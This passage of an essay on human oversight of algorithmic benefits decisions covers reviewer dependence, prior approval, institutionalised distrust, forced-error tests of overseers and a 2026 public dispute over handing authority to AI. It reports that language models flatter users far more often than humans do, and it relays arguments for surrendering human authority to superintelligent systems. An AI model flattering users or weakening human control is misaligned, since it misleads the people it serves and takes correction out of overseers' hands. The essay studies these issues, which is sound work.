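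A reviewer may lose her independence from a system even without a conflict of interest. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she perceives danger through its categories, and uses them even when she overrules it. After five years of reviewing a system's flags, a benefits official might likewise come to find irregular earnings suspicious in themselves, and see nothing odd when the system flags too many seasonal workers.

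Where nobody else can do the job, Baum and Laux suggest adding layers of oversight. The official handles individual flags, somebody outside her team looks for patterns across thousands of them, and somebody else checks that the agency follows the law. They also suggest software that shows the official where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark, such as the decisions of colleagues who assessed the same claims without seeing the flags.

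The extra layers depend on what the official writes down. If the log contains little except the word "confirmed", the person looking for patterns won't find many. Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the tension.

### Approval before use

Green would move the main decision to a time before any official sees a flag. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would have to write and publish a justification, which involves four steps:

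1. The agency checks that the use does not cross a red line. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, even if it became more accurate.
2. It considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that purpose.
3. If people and the algorithm are to work together, it shows by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and decide better with it. Researchers would start with lay people and go on to practitioners.
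4. It plans how to monitor the arrangement afterwards, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race.

The public or an elected body then approves or rejects the plan. This step is modeled on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Under Green's scheme, a trustworthy algorithm may handle most of a decision that needs little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it helps. The benefits agency could therefore use an algorithm to calculate an overpayment, but officials would choose between a stoppage and instalments.

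Green's main argument for prior approval is about accountability. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a face match, their chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under prior approval, the public could ask why the chief had adopted the system. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not solve this problem, because they would make an unjust system look more respectable.

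But elected bodies can approve bad systems too, particularly when the people affected are few or unpopular. The Dutch parliament passed the childcare law whose strict application ruined families. A written justification can also look more conclusive than it is. An agency can show that officials catch misread payslips, but it can't show that they protect fairness until somebody has chosen a definition of fairness. A council's approval of the system in March doesn't help the claimant whose payment stops by mistake in June, so she still needs someone to hear her case.

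### Institutionalised distrust

After the one-time approval, a reviewer's incentives still affect her work every day. Johann Laux addresses these incentives with institutionalised distrust, an idea from democratic theory. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts overrule governments because people in office may be incompetent or self-interested. These precautions are part of why citizens can trust the institutions.

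Laux would make the same assumption about anyone who oversees AI, and derives six principles from it. At the benefits agency, they could mean the following:

- **Justification.** The agency tests whether its officials can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates.** It changes its outside auditor every few years, so that no auditor goes easy on it to win the next contract.
- **Collective decisions.** Several officials decide the hardest cases together.
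- **Limited competence.** No single oversight body has all the power.
- **Justiciability and accountability.** Claimants can appeal and go to court.
- **Transparency.** The agency publishes how its oversight works and how well it performs.

The principles sometimes conflict. A new auditor is less likely to be captured but knows less about the system. Group decisions take more staff time. With three officials on each case, the agency's 1,000 hours cover about 667 decisions instead of 2,000. The benefit of a group decision depends on how independent the members are. If three officials are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. But if all three are misled by the same tax record, the majority does no better than one official.

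When two people review a decision, as the AI Act requires for face matches, either can veto the other, but they can't form a majority if they disagree. Each official may also relax because she expects someone else to find the mistake, which makes errors harder to catch and weakens responsibility even more.

### Colleagues, developers and claimants

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals develop their expertise by dealing with other people, so their ability to oversee a system also depends on their relationships, including those with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected. Banks therefore objects to treating oversight as an interaction between one person and one machine.

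An official who is unsure about a claim might once have asked a colleague, but she may feel no need to if the screen shows a precise risk score. Banks also worries about chatbots that flatter their users, and cites a study in which leading language models affirmed people's judgements 49% more often than humans did. Officials who get used to this may become less willing to hear criticism from colleagues. Banks wants professionals to help developers choose data and monitor models, instead of just receiving a finished product.

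The American child protection trial, in which groups of social workers discussed each family, gives this account some support. But good relationships are hard to require by law, and they can spread mistakes. The Dutch tax officials, judges and legislators were in contact with one another, yet they shared a wrong belief for years. An official who becomes friendly with the developers may find it awkward to tell them their system is bad. The agency could try Banks's idea on a small scale by giving officials an hour a week to discuss difficult claims and inviting a developer once a month.

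### Limits for systems too fast to review

None of this works if a system acts before anyone can look. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can correct the braking as it happens, but a person may be able to set its sensitivity, observe how the car behaves, and change the setting. The overseer then judges whether the limits on the system are tight enough, rather than whether each decision was acceptable.

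The benefits agency could cap automatic stoppages at 200 a day and check a sample every evening. If a broken data feed made every flag wrong, 200 people would lose their payments before someone noticed. With weekly checks, the number could reach 1,000 over five working days. The cap limits the damage, but it doesn't protect the first 200 people or prevent a kind of harm that nobody thought to limit.

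A benefits agency also rarely needs such speed, because a stoppage can usually wait a few days. In a guideline on Article 14 of the AI Act, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), considers a system that proposes how much aid a family should get. It recommends that an official validate every amount, because the decision is serious and there is no hurry. It also advises against relying on review after the event in high-risk uses, since the harm may be difficult to reverse. The guideline isn't binding, and the Act generally leaves a benefits agency free to choose the form of oversight.

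### Testing whether oversight works

An official who validates every amount may still be rubber-stamping, so a regulator needs a way to check. Langer and colleagues compare two methods. With a checklist, an auditor asks whether the official has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but an agency could meet every item on the checklist while its officials caught no errors. In an empirical test, researchers count how many wrong outputs officials notice and correct while working with the system for a set time. This requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not hold in another office or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using empirical tests where a checklist leaves doubt.

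AESIA describes a fairly practical version of the empirical test, in which the provider adds a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. For example, it might propose a sum that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official passes if she spots the problem, marks the proposal as wrong and enters the right range. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to an actual wrong decision.

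The test needs a fair number of errors. If an official catches 14 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. For a team that catches 140 out of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%, provided its members are similarly good at catching errors. The auditor must also count the correct outputs that officials change, or they could pass by rejecting everything.

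Officials who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual, so the result is best treated as an upper limit. Planting known errors in the live queue would avoid this problem, but the errors would have to be stopped before they took effect. AESIA also wants systems to record both the machine's proposal and the person's final decision. Those records can help identify officials who never disagree with the machine, but they aren't enough to determine who was right.

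Other functions of oversight need different tests. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an auditor can't simply count unfair outputs. To test whether the agency's reasons are useful, it could show its stoppage letter to 50 people and ask what evidence they would send if the income figure were wrong. If most don't know what to send, the letter has failed, even if it meets every formal requirement.

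Technical standards should eventually clarify some of this. Langer and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was a committee draft. In December 2025, AESIA described the European standard, prEN 18229-1, as still under development. That standard covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an agency could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible, while small firms might avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

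### When the system is better than any reviewer

Suppose the agency buys a system that errs on 1% of claims, and no official it can hire improves the results, even on the claims where the system is least accurate. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people should then stop intervening. When people decide with an AI's advice, they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they are least likely to follow the advice when it would help most. Decision-makers who know they do this should commit in advance to deferring to the AI.

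This is a strong argument against letting officials choose for themselves which flags to overrule. But an agency that commits itself to a system should also set a date to review that decision, because tax forms, benefit rules and claimants' jobs all change.

Rechecking claims can mislead an agency if its auditors are less accurate than the system. Suppose the system errs on 1% of claims and the auditors err on 3%, independently of the system. If they recheck 10,000 claims, they will disagree with the system 394 times but be right in only 97 of those cases. An agency that trusted the auditors would think the system was wrong nearly four times as often as it is. The auditors therefore need better evidence than anyone had at the time of the decision, such as written confirmation from employers, which they can get for a few hundred claims but not for all of them.

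A claimant who objects may herself supply evidence the system hasn't seen, such as a letter from her employer. The system is better than officials when both see the same records, but its past accuracy is a poor reason to dismiss an objection based on new evidence. The agency could let the system reconsider the claim with the letter included, as long as she can still appeal to a person, and then to a court, if it gets the answer wrong again.

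The value judgements also remain, because a better estimate of who was overpaid doesn't settle how much hardship is acceptable. A model trained to predict how lenient officials would be might match the average official better than any single official does. But it would be predicting officials' habits, including their prejudices. Someone would still have to decide whether those habits were good, and answer for the decision.

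So the agency could stop reviewing routine flags for errors, but it would need people to set the rules, audit results, hear claimants and decide unusual cases. These people have to know benefits law well, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that AI is taking over the work that keeps such knowledge sharp. The agency could keep officials in practice by having them decide a random sample of claims from scratch each month. Auditors could then compare these independent decisions with the system's.

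### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued in public about a much larger version of this question. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over authority is irrational or even unethical. They make the comparison that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

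Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future. Anthropic told Mills that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

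Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. On governing, he said no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate rule. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" for marketing while building much the same products. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

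The distinction is useful, but a benefits decision falls on both sides of it. Software can complete the task of comparing a payslip with a tax record, but stopping someone's benefits is also an exercise of state power. Software that applies a rule parliament chose and can change is arguably just completing a task, but if the software itself determines how much hardship a family should bear, it is governing, if only in a small way.

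Many completed tasks may also add up to a broader loss of understanding. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A parliament in that position could still vote on benefit rules but might not understand their effects. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody voted to have machines replace people. Amodei could reply that democratic governments are free to restrict automation, and he has named circumstances in which it may need to slow or stop.

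On 30 November, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His main concern was AI that builds better AI without people directing it. In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham quotes a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute says that companies already use AI to build their next models, but that how far this will go is highly uncertain. The agreement he proposes, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

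A country could keep control in this sense without reviewing individual decisions. Britain now lets organisations fully automate most significant decisions, as long as people can ask for human intervention afterwards. This fits Burnham's principle if "control" means being able to direct and stop a system, but not if it means a person must make every serious decision.
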